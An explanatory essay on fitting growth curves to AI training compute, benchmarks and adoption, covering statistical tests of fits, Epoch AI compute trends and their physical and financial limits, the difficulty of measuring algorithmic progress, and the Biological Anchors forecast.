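# What growth-curve fits to AI compute, capability and adoption can show about mechanism and take-off

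## Growth curves, how they are fitted and how a fit is tested

A growth curve is a formula for the size of a quantity at each moment. Biologists fit growth curves to populations, epidemiologists to outbreaks and market researchers to sales of new products. Forecasters of artificial intelligence fit the same curves to the computing power used to train a model, to scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), to the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and to users and revenue. The forecaster usually chooses a family of curves, uses a computer to find the member that passes closest to past observations, and extends that curve into the future.

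Most of the difficulty in fitting a growth curve comes from choosing the family of curves. Two curves can agree to within a few per cent on every observation so far and still give forecasts that differ tenfold a few years ahead.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

A quantity x grows exponentially when its proportional growth rate r is constant, so that it gains the same fraction of its current size in each short interval of a given length. The growth equation is dx/dt = r·x, and its solution is x(t) = x₀·e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. The quantity doubles every 0.693/r units of time, however large it has become. On linear axes the curve looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. The "knee" where it seems to take off depends on the scale of the plot, and an identical knee appears when an earlier stretch is enlarged. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where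 equal distances represent equal ratios, the curve is a straight line.

Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K, so the equation becomes dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K). When x is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x rises, the proportional growth rate falls, reaching r/2 when x is K/2 and approaching zero as x approaches K. Absolute growth is fastest at x = K/2, the inflection point. The curve is a symmetrical S on linear axes, and on a logarithmic vertical axis it starts as a nearly straight line and then flattens.

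Growth is superexponential when its proportional rate rises over time, so that doublings get shorter. In a mild case, the rate rises by the same amount every year and the quantity stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. It follows the equation dx/dt = k·x^(1+b), with k and b both greater than zero. When b = 1, the solution is x(t) = 1/(k·(T − t)), where T is the date at which the formula gives infinity, and each doubling takes half the time remaining before T. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next takes four, then two, then one, and infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. On a logarithmic axis, the curve bends upwards and becomes vertical at T. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail before T. Economists have suggested that a population might still follow it for a time, because more people produce more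 ideas, those ideas increase the food supply, and more food supports more people.

### Take-off

An AI take-off is a period in which AI progress keeps speeding up because AI contributes to AI research. Better systems do more of the research, which produces still better systems sooner, and those systems do even more of it.

In a take-off, doubling times would shrink, for example from twelve months to nine and then to six. In a steady exponential, they stay the same. If some measure of AI doubles every year for ten years, the tenth year adds 512 times as much as the first, which looks dramatic on a linear axis, but progress has not sped up in proportional terms.

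Shorter doubling times would not establish take-off either, since a laboratory can shorten them by spending more money or hiring more people. Take-off is a claim about the shape of growth and its cause, and a growth curve bears directly only on the shape. The data can also stay on a straight line on a logarithmic axis while AI does a good deal of AI research and feeds its own improvement, if research gets harder at the same pace as AI's help grows. A straight line does count against the idea that this help has so far outpaced everything that slows progress.

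The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale of measurement. Unlike a doubling of dollars or arithmetic operations, a doubling of a test score usually has no plain meaning, because the test's designer could have spaced the scores differently. A different spacing can turn a straight line into an exponential or the reverse.

### Description, forecast and mechanism

Forecasters use fitted curves to support claims of very different strength. A description covers how a quantity behaved between two dates and needs little more than accurate data to support it. A forecast adds the claim that the pattern will continue. A claim about mechanism specifies the causal process that produced the data, and therefore the conditions under which the pattern should break.

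The history of energy forecasting shows that a curve can describe past data well and still fail as a forecast. In 1977 Cesare Marchetti began to model the shares of coal, oil and other primary energies in world consumption with logistic substitution curves, and the resulting picture became a classic of the field. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, updated the data to the end of 2017. The curves had described more than a hundred years of history fairly well, but the shares of coal and natural gas began to deviate from them in the mid-1960s. Advocates of the method long dismissed the gap as temporary. Modis, himself an advocate, concludes that the old model is "unquestionably no longer valid".

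American oil production also departed from its fitted logistic, and the cause is easier to identify. Until about 2008 production closely followed the bell-shaped curve that goes with a logistic in cumulative output, and by then the logistic was 80% complete. Producers then adopted hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, and by the end of 2015 it yielded more oil than standard extraction. Modis treats fracking as a mutation with its own logistic and keeps the old curve for conventional oil, which it fits very well. That is a reasonable correction, but nobody could have made it from the data before 2008.

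The strongest argument for trusting logistic forecasts is about mechanism. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, says that the curve expresses a natural law wherever something able to multiply competes for a limited resource. The niche fills up under "natural circumstances", which he defines as all the types of event that occurred during the period the data cover. A competitor's new product counts if competitors launched new products throughout that period, but a nuclear war does not. This argument is useful because a forecaster can check these conditions before using the curve. But Modis also allows the reverse inference, from a good fit over a large section of an S-curve to the presence of logistic growth. That inference is much weaker, because a market that fills up, an oil province that runs down and an epidemic under lockdown can all produce an S-curve. Someone who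 wants to know what would change the ceiling needs to know which of these processes is at work.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

The difficulty follows from a small piece of algebra. Write the logistic as L(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), with t₀ the date of the inflection point, and set beside it the exponential that has the same early rate, E(t) = K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

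L/E = 1/(1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − L/K.

The ratio of a logistic to the exponential that matches its early growth equals 1 minus the fraction of the ceiling the logistic has reached. The logistic is therefore 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10% of the ceiling, and half the exponential at the inflection point. A logistic at 10% of its ceiling reaches the inflection point after only about 3.2 of its early doubling times. After another 3.2, it reaches 90% of the ceiling, and the exponential is ten times too high.

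A gap of 10% is small compared with the scatter in most real data. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reproduces a logistic fit to measurements of population density, with a ceiling of 79.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points around the curve. At a tenth of that ceiling, the logistic gives a density of 8.0% and the matching exponential gives 8.9%. The difference is well under half a standard deviation, and it doesn't reach one standard deviation until the logistic is at about 16% of its ceiling.

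More observations are of limited help in detecting the bend, because the forecaster has to estimate the early growth rate from the same data. The fitted exponential settles on a slightly lower rate, which removes most of the gap between it and the bending curve. If a series rises a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10% of its ceiling, and each observation has an independent error of 10%, detecting the bend at two standard errors takes about 240 evenly spaced observations. A list of record-setting AI models is far shorter.

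Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, generated data from logistic curves, added random noise, fitted logistics to the result about 35,000 times and tabulated how far the fitted ceiling was from the true one. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, with errors under 10% on each point, the fitted ceiling is within 20% of the true one at 90% confidence. Modis later restated the result with 95% confidence, and he still uses the tables. For conventional American oil, with 85% of the curve covered, he gets an uncertainty of 2.8% on the ceiling at 95% confidence. For fracking, with only 30% of the curve covered, the uncertainty is 30% at the same confidence level.

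The 30% figure, which sounds tolerable for a curve less than a third complete, depends on two assumptions. The first is that the true process is logistic. The simulated data were generated from a logistic, so the tables don't account for the possibility of some other curve. The second is that the data cover 30% of the curve, but that share depends on the fitted ceiling, which is the number in doubt.

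With only early data, errors in the rate and in the ceiling can also offset each other. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, reprint a plot from the older study of fits to the first 20% of the curve, where a slope 10% lower can go with a ceiling twice as high. They treat this pattern as an instance of a general trade-off between speed and yield. They also find that slower-rising epidemics ended with more cases across the countries they studied, and suggest that flattening the curve probably increased the number of people infected. The argument does not hold up well. In the simulation, noise pushes the two estimates in opposite directions, which can happen without any slower process causing a larger total. Across countries, a late lockdown could produce both the long tail and the large total, and the plotted case counts are not adjusted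 for population.

Modis reports that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure permits, and that noisier data make this bias worse. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates proved 18% too low ten years later, though this was within the error he would have quoted at 95% confidence. His contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, repeats the warning and plots the early spread of COVID-19 in the United States as two successive logistic steps. A forecaster who mistook the end of the first step for the ceiling would have greatly underestimated the spread.

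Epidemics offer a harder test because a good model of the mechanism exists. In the standard model of an outbreak, people pass from susceptible to infected to removed (recovered or dead). *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) adds a state for susceptible people in confinement, which they enter at a rate q and leave at a rate p. R₀ is the number of people one case infects at the start. If R₀·p/(p + q) is below 1, confinement is strong enough to make cases peak and fall. If it is slightly above 1, cases keep rising exponentially, but more slowly. The curve bends after a lockdown either way, so the bend alone cannot show that the epidemic is coming under control.

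The model, fitted to daily active cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March 2020, reproduced those data well. Of the parameter values compatible with the data, 26% led to a peak under the measures then in force, and 74% led to continued growth. The forecasts at the two ends of the 95% band were almost opposite. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April. This does not refute the forecast, which assumed the earlier measures. Forecasting improved less after the peak than one would expect. The data departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks, and a fit made three weeks past the peak still left a range of about three months for the date when cases would fall below 1,000.

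Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with synthetic data that contained no errors. The wide spread remained, because exponential growth amplifies small differences in the parameters, and more data did not always narrow it. An epidemic close to the threshold of control is an extreme case, and a series far from such a threshold may be easier to forecast. But the ambiguity of a slowdown still applies to AI, where slower growth may lead to a ceiling or to a lower exponential rate. The same ambiguity affects the dispute about whether the task lengths measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, follow a sigmoid (S-shaped curve).

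### Choices that decide a fit

Most fitting programs use least squares, which means they look for the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from the observations. The forecaster has to choose whether to calculate those differences from the raw values or from their logarithms. In the following invented series, the exponential doubles every year, and the logistic has a ceiling of 16, an early growth rate of 1.5 a year and its inflection point in year 3.

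| Year | Observed | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 13 | 16 | 13.08 |
| Sum of squared errors, raw values | | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Sum of squared errors, base-2 logarithms | | 0.09 | 8.5 |

The logistic fits better on raw errors, because the exponential misses the last and largest value by 3, a bigger raw error than any other in the table. The exponential fits much better on logged errors, because it is off by less than a third of a doubling in year 4, while the logistic starts two and a half doublings too low. For year 6, the exponential gives 64 and the logistic just under 16.

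Whether to fit a curve to raw values or to their logarithms depends on the errors in the data. Logs suit errors that are proportional to size, as in estimates of training compute that may be off by a factor of two at any date, while raw values suit errors of constant size. When a series grows fast, a fit to raw values depends mainly on the last few points, whereas a fit to logs gives the earliest points, which are often the worst documented, as much weight as the newest.

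The choice of start date can change the result as much. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) looks for the year in which the Internet overtook the compact disc in performance for audio. An exponential fitted to all the data puts the crossing in 1996, one fitted from 1995 onward puts it in 2001, and the data points themselves show it in 1998. For video the corresponding years are 2001, 2002 and 2002, so the choice sometimes matters little. A forecaster who picks the start date by looking at the plot for where the line seems to steepen uses the data twice, first to choose the date and then to estimate the slope. The usual error bars don't account for the first use.

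A forecast also depends on what is counted. Modis fitted logistics to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue, and the forecasts differed dramatically. The cumulative fit suits a company that will pass like a fad, and the quarterly fit suits one that is here to stay. The revenue data up to that point did not settle which of these Microsoft was. Cumulative series also never fall, and each total contains all the earlier ones, including their errors, so the points look smoother than the data they are summed from.

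A curve for AI data can likewise be fitted to all models or only to those that set records. A fit to all models describes the typical release, and its slope can drop just because more companies publish small, cheap models. A fit to record-setting models describes the frontier, which is usually what people want to know about, but the record tends to be higher when more models are released, even if nothing else has changed. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 models is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. Going from 10 releases to 100 would therefore raise the record by an average of one standard deviation even if the typical model did not improve.

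Finally, the curves differ in their number of parameters. An exponential has two, a starting level and a rate. A logistic adds a ceiling, and the general hyperbolic curve adds the exponent b. Both include the exponential as a limiting case (an infinite ceiling, or b equal to zero), so neither can fit worse than the exponential on the data used for the fit. In the invented series above, a logistic that starts at 1 with a ceiling of 40 and an early rate of 0.74 passes within 0.4 of every observation and has a smaller error than both candidates on both measures. Such a close fit is unsurprising with three adjustable parameters and only five points.

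### How to test a fit

R-squared, the statistic most often reported with a fitted curve, is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors around the curve to the squared deviations of the data from their mean. When a series rises a hundredfold, those deviations are so large that any curve rising at about the right pace will have an R-squared close to 1. For example, an exponential fitted on a log scale to noiseless data from the earlier logistic, which climbs from 0.1% to 10% of its ceiling, has an R-squared of 0.9999, although it is the wrong curve and will soon be ten times too high. With errors of 10% on each point, R-squared is about 0.994 for both the exponential and the true logistic.

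Plant pathologists have found the same thing. Hau, Amorim and Bergamin Filho (1993) fitted ten functions to epidemics of sugarcane smut, a fungal disease whose progress over time follows a double-S curve. Some of the functions were sums of two simple curves, and others were single curves with four or five parameters. All ten had a high R-squared.

Information criteria score how well a curve fits, with a penalty for each parameter. If the errors are normally distributed, Akaike's criterion (AIC) is, up to a constant, n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k, where n is the number of observations, RSS the sum of squared errors and k the number of parameters. A lower score is better. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k·ln(n), which is a larger penalty when there are eight or more observations. With 20 observations, adding a ceiling (one extra parameter) lowers the AIC if it cuts the sum of squared errors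 by more than about 10%, and lowers the BIC if it cuts it by more than about 14%.

These scores are useful, but they rank the candidate curves against each other and do not show whether any of them is good. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares eight curves, the winner is only the best of those eight. A score computed on raw values cannot be compared with one computed on logs without correcting for the change of scale. The standard formulas also treat errors as independent, but successive AI models share methods, data and often a developer. Six models in a row above the trend may therefore be one piece of evidence that the formula counts six times.

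In cross-validation, the forecaster fits the curve to some of the observations and measures its error on the rest, with no separate penalty for the number of parameters. If the held-out points are chosen at random, most of them have neighbours on both sides, so the test measures how well the curve fills gaps, whereas a forecast must extend the curve beyond the last observation.

The expanding-window test scores each candidate curve only on observations later than those it was fitted to. The forecaster might fit each curve to the first ten observations, score it on the ones that follow, then add the eleventh, refit, and repeat to the end of the series. Extra parameters bring no automatic advantage, since a curve that bends to follow noise in the early data will usually miss the later data. The scores should cover the same horizon as the forecast in question, because accuracy at three months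 is weak evidence of accuracy at five years. Long horizons are hard to test this way, because a six-year series contains few five-year forecasts, and those few overlap almost completely.

The test also shows little about whether a ceiling or a take-off is approaching, which is where the dispute over AI is sharpest. If the data follow a logistic curve that has so far reached 10% of its ceiling, an exponential that starts from the latest value and uses the true early growth rate will have missed by about 5% at most on forecasts one doubling ahead. With ordinary noise, it will probably beat a fitted logistic, because the early data cannot fix the logistic's ceiling. The exponential's accurate forecasts up to that point therefore give almost no information about the ceiling. An approaching take-off could be hidden in the same way if AI's share of the research were still too small to affect the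 series. Evidence for or against it would then have to come from the research process itself, for instance from measurements of how much of the work AI does and how much this speeds the work up.

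## Training compute as an exponential with measurable parts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. Of the AI data series, training compute is the easiest to fit with a growth curve, because a doubling has a clear meaning and the data span more than twenty orders of magnitude. It is also the product of quantities that can be measured separately, so a forecaster can check how much further each can grow.

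### Successive fits

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, made the first influential fit to training compute. It covered 15 fairly well-known systems from 2012 onwards that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in the network directly where they could. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. For AlexNet, an image classifier and the first system in the series, the two methods agreed to within 10%, at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fitted exponential doubled every 3.4 months, which is growth by a factor of about 11.5 a year.

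The fit failed almost at once as a forecast. A 300,000-fold rise since AlexNet implies that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of October 2017, used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much, while the fitted rate implied more than 500 times as much. Extended to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the 2018 rate gives 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run in its data, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the extrapolation is about 50,000 times too high. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At the same price per operation, the extrapolated run would have cost about $25 trillion.

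OpenAI had written that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, cited Ryan Carey's argument that physical and financial limits would constrain it within the decade. Carey's argument, which was based on hardware prices, was a better guide than the fitted line.

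Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, studied 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law (the doubling of components on a chip roughly every two years). After that, it doubled every 5.7 months for most models. They also identified a third group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, whose training compute doubled every 9.9 months.

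The larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months when restricted to OpenAI's period, so OpenAI had not miscalculated. The steep slope came from AlphaGo Zero and its close relatives, which sat far above everything else at the end of the series, where a point has the most influence on a fitted line. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to OpenAI fitting one line to two trends. But they admitted that they had picked the large-scale group by intuition and justified it afterwards with a statistical threshold. The AlphaGo programs may be outliers. The large-scale trend has also forecast poorly. Extended from early 2022, it gives a figure for Grok 4's training compute that is about 35 times too low, partly because the line runs through the middle of the large models and Grok 4 is the largest.

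In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates and a simpler rule, which counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by compute when it came out. Frontier compute had grown by a factor of 5.3 a year since 2010, but growth slowed to 4.2 a year around 2018. Including the two largest AlphaGo programs lowers the recent rate to 3.3. Epoch recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary.

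| Fit | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known, compute-heavy results | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale milestones | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale milestones | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
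| Epoch AI | Ten largest, without the AlphaGo outliers | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |

Epoch AI also tested whether growth had been hyperbolic. For all notable models, the hyperbolic curve had a slightly worse BIC than the exponential but beat it in 24% of resampled datasets, so the data could not rule it out. For frontier models, its BIC was far worse and it never beat the exponential in resampling. Frontier training compute therefore does not support a superexponential curve, and its main departure from exponential growth has been downwards.

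Epoch checked its growth rate by projecting training compute forward from GPT-3 at 4 to 5 times a year. The projections came close to its estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. This is a weak test, since both models were in the data that produced the rate. A stricter test uses only models released before GPT-3, whose training compute grew 3.2 times a year across all notable models and 6.9 times a year at the frontier. Projected to December 2023, these rates give about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵, falls between them, but the higher projection is fifteen times the lower after only three and a half years.

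### What the growth consists of

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip in use and the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential to each factor for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, run length by 1.53 and chip speed by 1.41. Multiplied together, these give 3.65, somewhat below the 4.17 measured directly, because the three figures are not available for every model. On a log scale, where the factors add, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, run length for a third and chip speed for the rest.

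The same growth can also be split into growth in spending and growth in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times. Their product, 5.2, is close to the 5 times a year that Epoch reports for frontier language models since 2020. On these figures, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had found a slower rise in costs, of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

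Run length can be counted twice here. If "spending" means the purchase price of the hardware, a longer run is a separate source of compute. If it means the cost of the run, with the price of the chips spread over their working life, a run that lasts twice as long already costs about twice as much. Cottier and colleagues measured cost the second way.

When exponentials are multiplied, their growth rates add, so the product can look like a single steady process while its parts change. If one part stops growing, the product continues as a slower exponential. For example, processor clock speeds stalled in the early 2000s because faster switching produced more heat than chips could shed. Manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip instead, and computing speed kept rising.

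### How long each part can grow

Training runs have a limit on their useful length because a developer who starts later can use better hardware and algorithms. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date, and hardware and algorithms together improve at a proportional rate g per year. Starting L years before that date gives L years of computing, but with technology only e^(−gL) times as good as at the deadline. The useful output is proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses growth of 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 times for hardware price-performance, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Frontier runs have been lengthening by 1.4 times a year since 2020 and would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute growth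 would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 to 6.5 months.

Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but chip supply is growing more slowly than the largest runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. To keep frontier compute on trend, training clusters need to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, even with runs still getting longer. The largest developers have closed the gap by taking a rising share of the world's chips, which cannot go on indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may be tied more directly to total chip production. To keep up the pace after that, the whole build-out would have to accelerate, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

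Power and construction time limit the compute available at each site. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. At one-third utilisation, a nine-month run on the whole site would use about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows 5 times a year from Grok 4, it will reach that level in mid-2027, so a run of this kind started in late 2026 would finish on trend. Meta's planned Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, but a nine-month run started there then would finish at about a third of the trend level. Someone may build a larger site, and developers can spread a run over several sites, but on known plans a single site will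 no longer be enough to stay on trend in 2028.

Capital is the remaining constraint. If costs rise 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $500 million, the largest training run of 2030 will cost about $260 billion, more than a quarter of what the industry now spends on infrastructure in a year. Epoch AI nonetheless judges that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030", which is possible if revenue grows enough to pay for it. But run length and chip supply both suggest slower growth before then, and training compute can keep growing 5 times a year only if investors spend enough to make up for both.

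### GPT-5 and the choice of models

Earlier GPT models each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain.

Epoch's explanation is that extra compute became more useful in post-training than in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new post-training methods for "reasoning models" could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Applying the new methods at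 GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage under pressure from competitors. Its total research compute probably still rose, because its spending on that compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The trend in the largest runs continued after GPT-5 because it tracks the models that use the most compute, which were no longer always the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs kept growing at about 5 times a year. Anyone who uses the compute trend to measure progress in the best models has to explain this gap. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total budget, and that scaling it further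 would then require scaling the whole run.

### How uncertain an extrapolated trend is

A straight line fitted to logged data carries an assumption about what happens after an unusual year. Ordinary regression treats the deviation as temporary, so the series should return to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead modelled technology costs as a random walk with drift:

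y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently moves the level from which later growth starts. After a year of slow growth, training compute would grow at the usual rate from a lower level, without catching up to the earlier trend.

If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

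(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second, τ²/m, comes from the error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate.

The transistor dataset, for example, has 38 yearly prices and therefore 37 changes, with a drift of −0.50 and noise K of 0.24. The central forecast is that the price falls by a factor of e⁵, or 148, over ten years. The squared error is 36/34 × (10 + 100/37) = 13.4, and its square root times 0.24 is 0.88. One standard error is therefore a factor of e^0.88, or 2.4, so the range is 62-fold to 360-fold. With only five changes and the same drift and noise, the squared error would be 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, one standard error would be a factor of 6.4, and the range would be 23-fold to 950-fold.

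Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. Correcting for this widens the factor for transistors from 2.4 to about 3.3.

Their data were unit costs, so the size of the errors does not carry over to training compute, but two of their results should make AI forecasters cautious. First, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The fastest-improving technology in their data was DNA sequencing, and training compute has risen about twice as fast, in logarithms, as sequencing costs fell. Second, estimating the drift from a short series adds to the forecast error. The series for frontier language models begins in 2020 and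 has about six yearly changes, so in a five-year forecast the error in the estimated drift adds nearly as much to the squared error as all the future shocks do.

### Why algorithmic progress is hard to separate from compute

Better algorithms let developers reach a given performance with less compute. If the compute required falls to a third each year, algorithmic progress is 3 times a year. Multiplying this by the growth in actual compute gives the growth in "effective compute". Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3 to 60 times a year. Epoch AI uses 3, with an interval from 2 to 6.

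The effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate, largely because both have improved steadily over time. Suppose a test score rises by a points for every tenfold increase in compute and by b points a year from better algorithms. If compute grows fivefold each year, which is 0.70 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, the score rises by 0.70a + b points a year. We can estimate that sum from the scores of successive models, but can learn little about a and b separately. A year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(b/a), so estimates of it are very sensitive to how the sum is divided between a and b.

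If a score rises 10 points a year while training compute grows fivefold, the estimate of algorithmic progress depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. If it adds 8.5 points, algorithms contribute about 4 points a year, equivalent to 3 times as much compute. If it adds 5 points, a year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to 20 times as much compute, and if it adds 4, to 63 times. All three versions fit the yearly scores equally well.

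Economists have a similar problem explaining the falling cost of manufactured goods. Costs may fall with time, or with cumulative production as firms gain experience. If production grows exponentially, both explanations give an exponential fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on each and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their accuracy does little to show which explanation is right.

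Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ because they measure different things. The compute needed to match an old result may fall at a different rate from the compute needed for a new one. Some methods may help large runs more than small ones, in which case no single figure applies at all scales. The reasoning methods behind GPT-5 helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, so an estimate depends heavily on whether it includes them. If a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a small one, the improvement in the small model could count as either better data or more compute.

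Training old and new algorithms at several scales would directly separate the effects of algorithms and compute. More ordinary model releases would not help much, because they usually combine new algorithms with more compute. In a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider the evidence on software progress weaker than most people realise and argue that experiments are the best way to improve it.

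### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report shows how much this uncertainty matters to a forecast. Cotra estimated how much compute training an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected the growth of effective compute to find when it would reach the required amount. Her central date fell in the 2050s.

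*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox to compare Cotra's assumptions with later data. She was close on spending and the price of compute, but she did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, which she put at 30% a year. Crox, using figures from Epoch, puts it at 200%.

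Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that did not yet exist. The article argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead, since matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the large gains. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model and expected many readers to change it.

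The effect on the date is large. In Crox's figures, actual compute grows 3.6 times a year and effective compute 10.7 times. If algorithmic progress were 1.3 times a year instead of 3, effective compute would grow only 4.7 times a year. At constant rates, a gap that takes 30 years to close at the slower rate takes just under 20 at the faster one. If the slower case also leaves out growth in run length of 1.4 times a year, the faster one takes about 15 years to close a gap that takes the slower one 30. Tom Davidson's 2023 revision, which added the effect of AI on AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043 without correcting the rate of algorithmic progress.

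Uncertainty about how much compute AGI needs adds a separate error to forecasts of its date, and records of past training runs cannot remove it. If training compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, a tenfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by about a year. If it grows by a factor of 4.7, the same error moves the date by about a year and a half. The requirements from Cotra's biological comparisons differed by many factors of ten, so even an accurate forecast of compute growth could lead to very different dates.

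Data collected since 2020 are enough to judge Cotra's growth rates, but not yet the date she forecast for transformative AI. The article calls a date in the 2050s implausible because current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but this compares one forecast with others. By 2022, Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040.

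## Benchmark scores and capability indices, and whether progress sped up in 2024

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, so its ceiling is known in advance. A model that scores 5% can double its score only 4.3 times before it reaches 100%, however much AI improves. Any curve that follows the scores must therefore flatten, and the flattening shows only that models are running out of unsolved tasks on that test. In practice, the ceiling can be lower than 100% because some tasks contain errors, and the floor can be higher than zero because random guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test.

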